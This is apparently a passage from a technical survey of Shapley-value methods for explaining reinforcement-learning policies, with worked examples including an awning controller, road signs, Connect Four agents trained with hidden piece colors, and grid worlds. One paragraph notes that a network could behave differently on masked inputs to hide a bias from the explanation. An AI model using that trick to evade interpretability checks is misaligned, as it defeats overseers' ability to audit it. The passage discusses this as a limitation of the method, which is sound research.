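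The engineer and the log reader could also answer their questions without Shapley values. The engineer could switch the previous command in each visited state and check whether the output changes. This is safer than relying on one marginal credit, because a sensor in a linear controller gets zero marginal credit whenever it shows its average reading, however large its coefficient. The log reader could use the coalition value of 0.9 directly. Shapley values are more useful when many features interact and we want to divide one output among them.

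*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that both versions have faults. Choosing between them by purpose doesn't remove those faults. A debugger who picks marginal values still has to deal with composite states, and an observer who picks conditional values gets credits that depend on how many redundant features the state contains. For example, if one sensor determines an action and we add an exact copy that the network ignores, the first sensor's conditional credit falls by half.

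Rozenfeld reports that Kumar and colleagues also saw the need for causal information as a limitation and a source of complexity. He replies that analysts who leave out causal assumptions make them implicitly. His point applies to anyone who wants to draw causal conclusions from the credits, but an observer who only wants to predict the action doesn't need a causal model.

### Causal Shapley values

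Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) developed causal Shapley values, which use interventions on the world instead of on the network's inputs. If we overwrite the speed that a driving policy receives, its other inputs stay the same. If we make the car go faster, its distance to the next junction soon changes too. The coalition value is

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid do(S_C=s_C)\bigr],$$

as in the argument of Janzing and colleagues, but now the features we set can change the others. As Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out, marginal values are the special case in which the inputs have no influence on each other.

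This gives nullity a third meaning. A feature is guaranteed zero credit if changing it in the world never changes the policy's output, either directly or through another feature. A feature that the policy ignores can still receive credit if it influences one that the policy uses, as the first of the two sensors did in the previous section.

For the awning, the previous command gets zero credit, because moving an awning doesn't change the weather. The command is correlated with the current reading only because earlier weather affected both. But the analyst has to know this, because someone who assumed that the earlier feature causes the later one would set *v* to 0.9 when only the previous command is known, and would get the conditional credits of 0.3 and 0.2.

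This mistake is easy to make with policies, since their states often include past actions, past observations or both. Some past actions do influence what the agent sees next, as when a robot moves its camera. A simulator can help, because we can change one feature, run the simulation forward and see what else changes. We can rarely do this in supervised learning.

Remman and colleagues' robot-arm study is the only test described so far of causal Shapley values on a policy. It had to include some doubtful causal links, so it tested a rough causal order more than an accurate causal model.

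### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge in a different way. They keep the conditional characteristic function but give some orders of the features more weight than others. If *w*(σ) is the weight of order σ, and *B*<sub>i</sub>(σ) is the set of features that come before *i* in that order, then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\sigma}w(\sigma)\bigl[v(B_i(\sigma)\cup\{i\})-v(B_i(\sigma))\bigr].$$

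The weights on the feature orders are never negative and add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. To include causal knowledge, we give zero weight to any order in which an effect comes before its cause. The credits still add up to the right total because the gains in each order do. However, we lose symmetry, because two equally informative features can get different credit if one always comes before the other.

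Asymmetric values can give an ignored feature even more credit than ordinary conditional values do. If we put the awning's previous command first because it came first in time, this unused feature gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is four fifths of the credit, and the sensor reading gets 0.1. These numbers make sense if we want to know how much the current reading adds to what we already knew from the log, but they would badly mislead someone trying to debug the network.

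Asymmetric Shapley values change the weights and sacrifice symmetry, as Rozenfeld says. Rozenfeld describes causal Shapley values the same way, but they change *v* instead and can keep equal weights for all orders.

### Limiting interventions to plausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Two of them, Blöbaum and Minorics, had written the earlier causal argument for marginal values with Janzing. ManifoldShap keeps the idea of setting inputs but discards composite states that fall outside a chosen region *Z*. If the inputs don't influence each other, the coalition value is

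$$v(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(s_C,S_{\bar C},a)\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_C,S_{\bar C})\in Z\}\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl((s_C,S_{\bar C})\in Z\bigr)}.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the composite state is in *Z* and 0 otherwise. In practice, we can draw composite states as in the marginal calculation, discard those outside *Z* and average the policy's output over the rest. Changing the policy outside *Z* then does not affect the credits.

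The region might contain every input whose probability density is above some threshold, or the densest region that holds 99% of the data. Analysts can also train a classifier to recognize plausible inputs. The state being explained must be in *Z*, so a very unusual state may have no explanation.

How ManifoldShap treats an ignored feature depends on *Z*. If *Z* includes everything, the result is the marginal values. In the road sign example, if *Z* contains only the two signs on the route, the result is the conditional values, and the distance receives a quarter-point of credit when the network follows the arrow. The table shows how the awning's credits depend on the method and on *Z*.

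| Method | Credit to reading | Credit to previous command |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, with no influence between the features | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, with the previous command first | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ManifoldShap, with all four states in *Z* | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, without the two rarer states | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two rarer states, in which the weather has just changed, each make up 5% of the controller's steps. If the density threshold excludes them, the previous command appears to determine the reading, and its credit rises from zero to 0.25, which is more than the conditional approach gives it. The credit ManifoldShap gives therefore doesn't always fall between the values from the other two approaches.

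Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets zero credit if *Z* limits each feature separately, for instance to a range of speeds and a range of positions, and the ignored feature is always within its own range. Data with correlated features rarely fill such a box. When *Z* has another shape, the ignored feature's value can affect which composite states we keep, and therefore the average.

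They defend this credit by arguing that a model is mainly characterized by its behavior on plausible inputs. If an input's plausibility depends on a feature, we can write another function that uses the feature and gives the same outputs throughout *Z*, so giving the feature zero credit would be misleading. But a supporter of conditional values could make the same argument about the road signs. If we can't tell from the network's behavior on the route whether it uses the arrow or the distance, that would also be a reason to credit both.

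### Testing ManifoldShap on an ignored feature

In one test, Taufiq and colleagues used two Gaussian features and a function that returned the first and ignored the second. They varied the correlation between the features and set the density threshold so that *Z* contained about 99% of the data.

When the features were uncorrelated, the marginal and conditional approaches both gave the second feature credits close to zero. As the correlation increased, the conditional credits spread further from zero, as the two-sensor formula predicts. ManifoldShap's credits stayed much closer to zero, though not as close as the marginal ones. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap and the conditional approach gave similar results, because almost all the data then lie near a line and few composite states with mismatched values remain in *Z*.

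A second test measured how often each method gave the ignored feature more credit, in absolute value, than the feature that determined the output. It used 500 cases and a correlation of 0.85. The function was then changed to respond strongly to the second feature, but only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data.

| Method | Original function | Function changed outside the data |
|---|---|---|
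| Marginal | 0% | More than 50% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | More than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The conditional figure for the original function agrees with the two-sensor formula, which gives 32%. ManifoldShap did well on both functions, whereas marginal values did well only when the function behaved the same way everywhere. But Taufiq and colleagues counted the marginal credits of the original function as correct, so they had already assumed that an ignored feature should receive no credit. Their test shows that ManifoldShap can approximate those credits when the marginal calculation goes wrong, which is useful to someone who accepts that assumption.

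They also shrank *Z* for two features related by a sine wave. When *Z* held 90% or 85% of the data, credits for the ignored feature stayed closer to zero than the conditional credits. At 80%, the ignored feature's credits were no longer centered on zero. An analyst could easily choose a threshold in that range without knowing which credits it would distort.

With 100, 200 or 500 features, each pair correlated at 0.9, ManifoldShap gave the most credit in more than 80% of cases to the feature that determined the output on nearly all the data. The conditional approach did so in fewer than half, because it divided the credit among a growing number of correlated features.

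Taufiq and colleagues ran a test on real defendants' records, using the kind of disguised classifier that can fool marginal values. They added columns that were strongly correlated with race but had no effect on decisions about real defendants. Conditional values ranked one of these columns first more often than race, and ManifoldShap never did. The test's design favored ManifoldShap, because the disguise and the explanation used the same learned boundary between real and artificial records. An analyst who had to estimate the boundary independently might do worse.

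Taufiq and colleagues also criticize the method in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input. This reduces the influence of implausible inputs, but it explains the product instead of the model. In their example, the two features are independent standard Gaussians and the function is exp(*x*<sub>1</sub>²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−*x*<sub>1</sub>²/2), which cancels the function, so the product depends only on *x*<sub>2</sub> and all the credit goes to the feature that the function ignores. The function's average is infinite here, so its marginal credits don't exist, but limiting both features to a finite range would fix this without changing the result.

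ManifoldShap and asymmetric Shapley values seem to have been tested only on supervised models and simulated functions. For a policy, a natural choice of *Z* would be the set of all states the environment allows, such as every legal board in a game, including those the agent never reaches. This choice doesn't require an estimated density and excludes impossible states, but the network might have had little training on some of the states that remain.

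### Where opinion stands

There is less agreement on the conditional definition than *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests. The paper says that this definition has become standard, and leaves marginal values out of its comparison. It cites Lundberg and Lee for the convention, but their KernelSHAP software computes marginal values. In 2024, Rozenfeld called conditional and marginal values by far the most popular approaches and described the published recommendations as contradictory. He recommended avoiding conditional values whenever features are correlated.

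Sarpong and Commey (2026) don't choose a side in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that mostly covers work published up to the end of 2024. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that the characteristic function is often the most consequential one for Shapley values. They think asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want studies to report their choices.

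That is good advice, but the awning example shows that the choice doesn't always depend only on preference. If an engineer wants to know whether the controller copies its last command, a credit of 0.2 is a poor answer whichever axioms the engineer prefers.

Sarpong and Commey also go too far in saying that marginal and conditional coalition values give different Shapley values whenever the features are dependent. If a policy takes the same action everywhere, every feature receives zero credit under both approaches. Each sensor's credit is also the same under both approaches for the two-sensor controller with equal coefficients and perfectly correlated readings.

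## Training the policy itself on hidden features

The approaches so far take a trained policy and work out its outputs for partial inputs. We can instead train the policy on partial inputs, so that it learns an output for every coalition and we can read the coalition values directly from it.

The oldest version of this idea is to train a separate model for each coalition, using only the features in that coalition, as Štrumbelj and colleagues did for classifiers in 2009. Frye and colleagues could do the same for their drug survey because ten features require only 1,024 models. But the number of models doubles with each added feature. Twenty features would require 1,048,576 policies, which would take about 120 years to train one after another at an hour each.

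Wäldchen and colleagues trained a single network on randomly chosen coalitions instead. Their task was Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows. The first to get four pieces in a line wins.

### Hiding the colors of the pieces

The features in this study are the colors of the pieces on the board. The network always receives the positions of the pieces, because they determine which columns still have room. Hiding colors can therefore lead to a bad move, but it shouldn't force an illegal one.

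The input grids described earlier make this possible. If we erase a piece from its color grid, the grid of empty squares still shows that the piece's square is occupied.

On turn *t* of each training game, the procedure is:

1. Draw a share *h* at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, with every value equally likely.
2. Multiply *h* by *t*, round down, and hide the colors of that many randomly chosen pieces.
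3. Give the resulting board to the network, which has no memory of earlier turns, and let it choose a column.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents this way. FI (full information) always received the complete board. PI-50 (partial information) had a maximum share of 0.5, and PI-100 had a maximum of 1.

All three learned by playing against themselves with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and −2 for an illegal move.

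When every color is hidden, the network still receives the pattern of occupied squares, so *v*(∅) is the probability of the move given that pattern, and the credits account only for how the colors change that probability. In the conditional and marginal approaches, *v*(∅) was the overall frequency of the action.

### The cost in playing strength

To measure how much this training weakens play, Wäldchen and colleagues played their agents against a tree search program, which simulates many games before each move. They included an earlier agent by Crespo, whose network design they had extended. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games for three numbers of simulations. The last row shows how many of the 41 moves in a game between two perfect programs each agent rated as most likely.

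| Test | Crespo's agent | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 500 simulations | 0.92 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| Win rate, 1,000 simulations | 0.896 | 0.936 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
| Win rate, 2,000 simulations | 0.825 | 0.91 | 0.497 | 0.328 |
| Optimal moves, out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

PI-50 predicts as many optimal moves as FI but wins far fewer games against tree search. The optimal moves all come from one perfect game, so none of the 41 positions follows a mistake. The games against tree search cover many more kinds of position and are probably a better guide to how much hiding features during training weakens play. PI-50 is still a capable player. Wäldchen and colleagues say they couldn't beat it.

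The agents also played with random colors hidden. None of them beat a perfect program, so the measure was how long each game lasted. A random player loses to the perfect program after an average of 12 turns, while a second perfect program lasts 41. Of the three agents, FI lasted longest with the complete board, but its games shortened toward the random player's level as more colors were hidden. PI-50 lasted slightly less long than FI with the complete board, but it outlasted the random player even with every color hidden. PI-100 had the shortest games of the three with the complete board, and they got slightly longer as more colors were hidden.

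All three agents won less often as more colors were hidden, both against tree search and against copies of themselves that received the complete board. This wasn't guaranteed, because an agent trained on partial boards could adapt to a typical amount of missing information and play worse when given more information. There is a hint of this effect in PI-100's game lengths, but not in its win rates.

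### Shapley values from the network's own output

Let *a*\* be the move that the network rates as most likely on the complete board *s*, and let *s*<sup>(C)</sup> be the same board with only the colors in *C* showing. The characteristic function is

$$v(C)=\pi\bigl(s^{(C)},a^*\bigr).$$

We can evaluate each coalition with one run of the network. We don't have to find matching states or build composite ones, because training included boards with missing colors.

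Wäldchen and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by sampling orders of the pieces. They calculated that about 26,500 orders would bring a credit within 0.01 of its exact value with 99% probability. Their formula assumes a range of 1, but a gain can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the same bound requires about 106,000 orders. With 26,500 orders, the error is at most 0.02 with 99% probability.

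PI-50's training never hid more than half the colors. Partial Shapley values stay within that limit by using only the orders in which at least half the colors come before the feature in question. They provably keep symmetry, linearity and nullity but lose efficiency.

Suppose any one of four features is enough for a policy to choose an action with certainty, and the policy chooses that action half the time when it receives none of them. With ordinary Shapley values, the first feature in each order gets the whole gain of 0.5, so each feature's credit is 0.125. Partial values use only the orders in which at least two features come before the one we are assessing. Adding a third or fourth feature changes nothing, so all four get zero credit.

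Beechey and colleagues criticize the Connect Four study for this reason. They point out that a feature may matter only when enough other features are missing, and conclude that the method can't satisfy Shapley's axioms. This is true of the partial values, although they violate only one of the four axioms. Ordinary Shapley values computed from PI-100 satisfy all four, as they do for any *v*, but the problem with PI-100 is in the coalition values themselves.

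### A test on winning moves

When a move completes a line of four, we have a good idea which pieces should get the credit. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 boards from self-play on which the agent was about to win and gave the winning move a probability of at least 90%. They treated the pieces that formed a line with that move as the correct explanation, then counted how many of the three pieces with the most credit were among them.

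The partial Shapley values generally did well, with at least two correct pieces on at least 75% of the boards. The best results came from PI-50 with up to half the colors hidden. Including coalitions with fewer colors made the results worse for both PI-50 and PI-100.

This is surprising for PI-100, whose training had included boards with nearly all the colors missing. Wäldchen and colleagues found that with more than half the colors hidden, PI-100's output was essentially random on many boards. They suggest that the best move becomes ill-defined when the network receives so little information, and that nothing else in the training objective was strong enough to make the output sensible.

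### When the reward doesn't determine the output

The awning controller from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose we train it with hidden features and reward it equally for lowering the awning in rain and raising it in dry weather. As before, it rains half the time, and the previous command matches the current weather 90% of the time.

If the controller receives only a previous command to lower, it earns the most reward by lowering the awning every time. The coalition's value is therefore 1, whereas the conditional average was 0.9. If it receives neither feature, rain and dry weather are equally likely, so every probability of lowering earns the same average reward. This probability, *e*, is the empty coalition's value. The other coalitions all have a value of 1, so each feature's credit is (1 − *e*)/2. That is 0.5 if *e* is 0, 0.25 if *e* is 0.5, and 0 if *e* is 1.

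PPO usually includes a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the action probabilities are more even. With equal rewards, the bonus would favor *e* = 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the part of the objective that improves the moves. A simplified calculation suggests how weak this is. If we choose the probabilities for a single decision to maximize the expected reward plus 0.01 times the entropy, the solution is

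$$\pi(a)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{0.01}\right),$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward after action *a*. In Connect Four, turning one loss in a hundred games into a win raises the expected reward by 0.02. According to the formula, this makes a move about 7.4 times as likely. Errors in what the network has learned about each move could easily be larger than that, so small accidents of training can produce a strong preference for an arbitrary column.

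Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the expected return of each action. Even with almost no information, the best prediction is well-defined, for instance an even chance of winning. For supervised models, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong one.

They didn't test either idea. Also, Q-learning would help only if we divided the predicted return among the features. If we instead explained which action has the highest prediction, small differences between predictions could again decide the result.

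The problem comes from training on rewards, not from hiding features. We could instead train the network on partial boards to reproduce the probabilities it gives on complete boards. If we minimized squared error, the best output would be the average of those probabilities conditional on the visible features, which is uniquely determined even when every move earns the same reward.

### How often training includes each coalition

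The random hiding rule also determines how often each coalition occurs in training. PI-100's rule makes every number of hidden colors from 0 to *t* − 1 equally likely. This suits Shapley values because a feature is equally likely to take each position in a random order, so the coalition of features before it is equally likely to be any size.

The exception is the board with every color hidden, which training practically never includes. Because the rule rounds down, it would hide every color only if the random share were exactly 1. Yet each piece comes first in a fraction 1/*t* of the orders, where its gain is measured from this board's value, *v*(∅). The total credit to be divided also depends on *v*(∅), so both quantities depend on the policy's output for a board it practically never saw in training.

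A different rule could leave a much bigger gap. Suppose we flip a coin for each of 20 features to decide whether to hide it. Only about one input in 5,000 will have two or fewer features visible. But in a Shapley calculation, 15% of the gains start from a coalition of two or fewer features. The network would have been trained on few of the inputs that determine those gains.

Even when the coalition sizes are right, a board with 20 pieces has more than a million coalitions, so the network has to generalize to most of them from similar boards. It was trained to do this for random selections, but it may do less well on a selection chosen deliberately, such as one that shows only the pieces in a corner. During training, a missing color carried no information about the position, but it does when a method chooses the colors after examining the board.

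### A tournament between explanation methods

Wäldchen and colleagues compared explanation methods by using them to select which piece colors PI-50 receives. On each turn, a method scores every piece on the complete board by its importance to PI-50's most likely move. The half of the pieces with the largest absolute scores keep their colors, and PI-50 chooses a move from this partial board. The opposing side does the same with a different method.

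Most of the methods estimate importance from the network's internal structure. The gradient method measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the board. GuidedBackprop, LRP, DeepTaylor and DeepSHAP pass scores backward through the layers using different rules. The Frank–Wolfe method, named after the optimizer it uses, searches for a small set of colors that preserves the probability of the move. The same kind of method produced the bird's head discussed earlier.

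Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Wäldchen and colleagues gave the individual results in a conference talk. The table shows each method's win rate against an opponent that received the complete board and against one that received a random half of the colors, along with its average win rate against the other seven ways of choosing half the colors.

| How the colors were chosen | Against the complete board | Against a random half | Average against the other seven |
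|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedBackprop | 0.254 | 0.861 | 0.634 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.294 | 0.848 | 0.624 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.263 | 0.871 | 0.623 |
| Gradient | 0.217 | 0.819 | 0.540 |
| DeepTaylor | 0.226 | 0.805 | 0.535 |
| LRP | 0.167 | 0.810 | 0.517 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.113 | 0.676 | 0.341 |
| Random half | 0.065 | – | 0.187 |

The three leading methods were almost even in their games against each other, so their order in the table means little. They had a clearer lead over the gradient method, winning about 57% to 59% of games. The choice of colors greatly affects how well the player does: a player given a random half of the colors won only 13% of its games against one given the half chosen by DeepSHAP.

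The tournament measures whether the chosen colors lead PI-50 to a good move, but colors can do this without being the reason for its original choice. The Frank–Wolfe method tied for first place even though it was worse than the partial Shapley values at finding the pieces in a winning line. It often selected pieces that led PI-50 to the right move for a different reason.

Sampled Shapley values weren't in the tournament, but on the winning-move test they did much worse than DeepSHAP, GuidedBackprop, LRP and the gradient method. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that unstable outputs on boards with few colors caused this. That explanation is less convincing for the partial values, which leave those boards out. The result counts against the idea that satisfying Shapley's axioms makes a method better at finding the important pieces.

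The tournament boards also differed slightly from those PI-50 was trained on. When the number of pieces is even, the tournament hides the colors of exactly half of them, but the training rule rounds down and so almost never hid that many. One extra missing color probably makes little difference. The deliberate choice of colors departs further from training and could favor some methods over others.

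### Whether this can explain an existing policy

Beechey and colleagues doubt that training on partial inputs is suitable for explaining an agent, though they call it a promising direction for future work. They object that retraining for each coalition might not converge and that the new policy would solve a different problem. They add that changing the training process rules out explaining a policy that has already been trained.

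The Connect Four agents provide mixed evidence about convergence. PI-50 learned to play well with up to half the colors hidden, so partial information doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But PI-100 was weaker even with the complete board, and many of its outputs on boards with few colors visible were arbitrary.

The objection about solving a different problem is much weaker when we train the same agent we want to explain. PI-50 has no original policy to match. When we hide some colors and record its response, we observe how it behaves on a kind of input it was trained to handle.

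Training with hidden features also changes the dispute over whether ignored features should receive credit. An awning controller trained this way will use the previous command whenever the sensor reading is missing. Credit for that command then reflects something the network does, even if the command makes no difference when the reading is available.

There is no similar reply for someone who already has a policy. PI-50's credits can't explain FI, which has different weights and plays much better. The owner of FI would have to replace it with PI-50 to get these explanations, and the win rate against the 1,000-simulation program would fall from 93.6% to 66%. A larger network or longer training might reduce that drop.

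Wäldchen and colleagues argue that their approach also makes deception harder. To hide a bias from the explanation, someone would have to change how the network behaves on inputs like those it was trained on, and performance tests could detect this. However, a hidden color leaves a recognizable blank in the input, so a network could follow one rule on complete boards and another on partial ones. A performance test would detect this only if the network played worse under the second rule.

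Connect Four suits this approach unusually well because the legal moves depend only on which squares are occupied. The same is true of Hex and almost true of Go, where a few rules also depend on the stones' colors or on earlier positions. In chess and checkers, legal moves depend much more heavily on the color and type of the pieces. Images raise another difficulty. Hiding pixels at random removes little information because a network can often infer a hidden pixel from its neighbors. In their talk, Wäldchen and colleagues said extending the method to real-world tasks would be challenging and recommended using it mainly to evaluate explanation methods.

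Some recent work leaves the trained agent unchanged. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) addresses the same problem of undefined partial inputs but uses the conditional characteristic function instead. Qian and colleagues do the same for agents that play Atari games. Beechey and Şimşek train a separate network on masked inputs to predict the finished policy's outputs, so the agent keeps its original skill.

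## Explaining actions, returns and value estimates with different coalition values

So far, a coalition's value has been the probability of an action, or the expected action when actions are continuous. It can also measure how well the agent does, using the agent's return, which is the total reward it collects from some point onward, sometimes with later rewards given less weight.

In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues define three kinds of game. The players are always the state features, but the coalition values differ:

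- In the action game, the value is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in the coalition.
- In the return game, it is the return the agent would get if it acted on those features alone.
- In the value-estimate game, it is a prediction, made from those features alone, of the return of an agent that still receives the whole state.

A feature can get positive credit in one game, zero in another and negative credit in the third, all in the same state.

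### The return with features hidden

To find *v*(*C*) for the return from a state *s*:

1. Work out the probability of each action in *s* when only the features in *C* are known.
2. Set the probability of any action that is unavailable in *s* to zero, and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
3. Start the agent in *s*. Whenever it is in *s*, it uses the probabilities from step 2. In every other state, it follows its full policy with all features known.
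4. Calculate the expected return, or average the returns from many simulated episodes.

In symbols,

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\bigl[G_t\mid S_t=s\bigr],$$

where *G*<sub>t</sub> is the return from step *t*, and π<sub>C</sub> is the policy that uses the partial-information probabilities in *s* and agrees with π everywhere else. Because the agent behaves normally outside *s*, any change in its return comes from what it knew in *s*.

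Because of step 2, the return game can use different probabilities from the action game. Suppose that in tic-tac-toe the averaged policy gives a probability of 0.2 to an occupied square and 0.4 to the only good move. After rescaling over the legal moves, the good move has a probability of 0.5.

Step 1 needs a rule for partial inputs, so the choice between conditional and marginal values matters here too. Beechey and colleagues use the conditional policy average but note that the marginal version would also work.

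In the road-sign example, each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10. From the first sign, (right, 10), the vehicle needs two turns, so its return is 8. Turning left there would lead to another route of the same length. At the second sign, (left, 2), turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the vehicle off the map for a return of −1.

The table gives the return for each coalition for Agent A, which uses only the arrow, and Agent B, which can use either reading.

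| Sign | Agent | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (right, 10) | A or B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (left, 2) | A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| (left, 2) | B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first sign, the arrow affects which way the vehicle turns but not the return, so it gets credit in the action game and none in the return game. At the second sign, a random turn gives an average return of 4, and the Shapley values divide the remaining 5 among the features.

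The conditional average gives Agent B's values for any network that turns the correct way at both signs. For the marginal version, let *p* be the network's probability of turning right at the composite sign (right, 2), and *q* its probability of turning right at (left, 10), as before. The credits at the second sign are 2.5(1 + *p* − *q*) for direction and 2.5(1 + *q* − *p*) for distance. A network that follows the arrow has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which gives Agent A's credits of 5 for direction and 0 for distance.

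For continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian policy centered on the average action, but leave the details to later work. For the pendulum controller that applies +2 in half of the matching states and −2 in the other half, that average is zero. If a strong torque in either direction would swing the pendulum up but a weak one would not, the Gaussian policy would usually fail, while an agent that copied the action from a randomly chosen matching state would usually succeed. Their returns would therefore be very different even though both policies have the same expected action.

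### From action credits to return credits

If the agent can't come back to *s* in the same episode, we can get the return credits directly from the action credits. Let *q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return when the agent takes action *a* in *s* and then follows its full policy. The coalition's value is the average of *q*(*s*, *a*), weighted by the partial-information probabilities. By linearity, feature *i* gets

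$$\phi_i^{\text{return}}=\sum_a q(s,a)\,\phi_i^{a},$$

where φ<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup> is its credit for action *a*, calculated with the rescaled probabilities from step 2.

At the second road sign, the conditional credit for each feature is 0.25 for turning left and −0.25 for turning right. The return credit is therefore 9 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 2.5. At the first sign, both turns are worth 8, so the terms cancel.

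In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues found that in one state of a grid world, the *x*-coordinate got more credit than *y* for the best action but the same credit for the return. This is because the formula includes every action, and knowing *x* also made the worst action more likely, which offset its advantage.

When the agent can return to *s*, the relationship is no longer linear. In the grid with two starting squares, an agent that goes east from state 1 with probability *p* spends an average of 1/*p* steps there. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the return from state 2 is 7, so the return from state 1 is 7 − 1/*p*.

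| Features known in state 1 | Probability of going east | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 |
| *y* only | 1/3 | 4 |
| *x* only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

The return credits are 4 for *x* and 2 for *y*, so *x* gets only twice as much credit as *y*, compared with eight times as much in the action game. Raising the probability of going east from 1/7 to 1/3 saves four steps, but raising it from 1/3 to 1 saves only two.

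### Returns depend on places the agent normally avoids

If two networks give the same outputs in every visited state, they get the same conditional credits in the action game. Their credits in the return game may still differ, because a different action in *s* can take the agent to states it normally never visits, where the networks' outputs may differ.

At the first road sign, the direction and distance each get zero credit only if the vehicle would follow the alternative route successfully. Suppose another network behaves identically on the usual route but would drive off the map at the second junction of the alternative route. Turning left at the first sign would then give a return of −2 instead of 8. The average return with neither feature known would be 3, and the direction and distance would each get a credit of 2.5.

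This is less troubling than relying on the output for a composite state, because the alternative route exists and the vehicle really would fail there if it turned left. But calculating credits in the return game requires a simulator, a model of the environment or suitable records of other behavior, while calculating them in the conditional action game requires only the policy and the states it visits. Beechey and Şimşek, who train networks to estimate these coalition values, therefore handle the return game differently from the other two.

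### Estimates of the return

Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. An outside observer could make such estimates too, possibly from information the agent doesn't use. In the value-estimate game, Beechey and colleagues average an estimate *v̂* over the visited states that match the known features:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

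Of all functions of the known features, the average is closest to the full estimate in squared error, for the same reason as in the action game. Hiding features doesn't change the agent's behavior, so every estimate refers to the return the agent gets with all features known.

At the first road sign, the estimate is 8 when either or both features are known and 8.5 when neither is, so each feature gets −0.25. At the second sign, the estimate rises from 8.5 to 9, so each gets 0.25. A sign reading 10 miles indicates a longer trip than one reading 2 miles, and the right arrow carries the same information because the vehicle sees it only at the first junction. The negative credits reflect this longer trip and don't mean that the first sign makes the vehicle perform worse.

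Beechey and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two games using Gridworld-A, the 2 × 2 block in which the agent always goes north. The goals lie just above the block, and the rewards match those in the road-sign example. The return is 8 from the lower row (states 1 and 2) and 9 from the upper row (states 3 and 4).

| Features known in state 1 | Estimated return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8 |
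| *x* only | 8.5 | 8 |
| *y* only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

In the value-estimate game, *y* gets −0.5 because an observer can tell from it that the agent is farther from the goal, and *x* gets zero. In the return game, both get zero because the agent goes north whatever it knows. The two features are independent here, so marginal values would be the same, and the attributions differ between the games only because the coalition values measure different things.

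Beechey and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example shows the opposite pattern. An agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every game ends in a draw, so the value estimate is zero for every coalition and all nine squares get zero credit.

Now suppose the opponent has two squares in a line and the agent must block the third. In the return game, the opponent's two squares get the most credit, because the agent is more likely to block if it knows about them. Any other move loses, so the expected return is the probability of blocking minus 1. The return credits are therefore the same as the action credits for the blocking move, after rescaling the probabilities.

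Some earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which amounts to a marginal version of the value-estimate game. Beechey and colleagues put Schreiber and colleagues' traffic-light study in this group, along with work on emergency control in power grids. Using these studies' results to explain behavior would be a mistake even if the features were independent.

Credits for value estimates may still be useful for choosing actions. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither on each turn. The game then ends with probability 0.5 and gives a reward of 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps every 5 and 6 and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show 3 and 6, the 3 gets a credit of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23. In every state, a die gets negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

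Beechey and colleagues suggest that such credits could identify features the agent should try to change. The dice example suits this use especially well because each action directly replaces one or both features. In the tic-tac-toe position, however, all the value-estimate credits are zero even though only one move avoids defeat.

### Hiding a feature at one state or throughout an episode

The return game above hides features only in the state we want to explain. The 2023 paper also has a version that hides them in every state from then on. Beechey and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to improve the road system by finding out which parts of a driving system's observations matter most overall. Road markings might matter a little in many places, while an approaching ambulance matters a lot in a few.

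We can compare the two versions in the grid with two starting squares.

| State | Credits when hidden in that state only: *x*, *y* | Credits when hidden throughout: *x*, *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2 | 4.5, 2 |
| 2 | 0.33, −0.17 | 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.17 |
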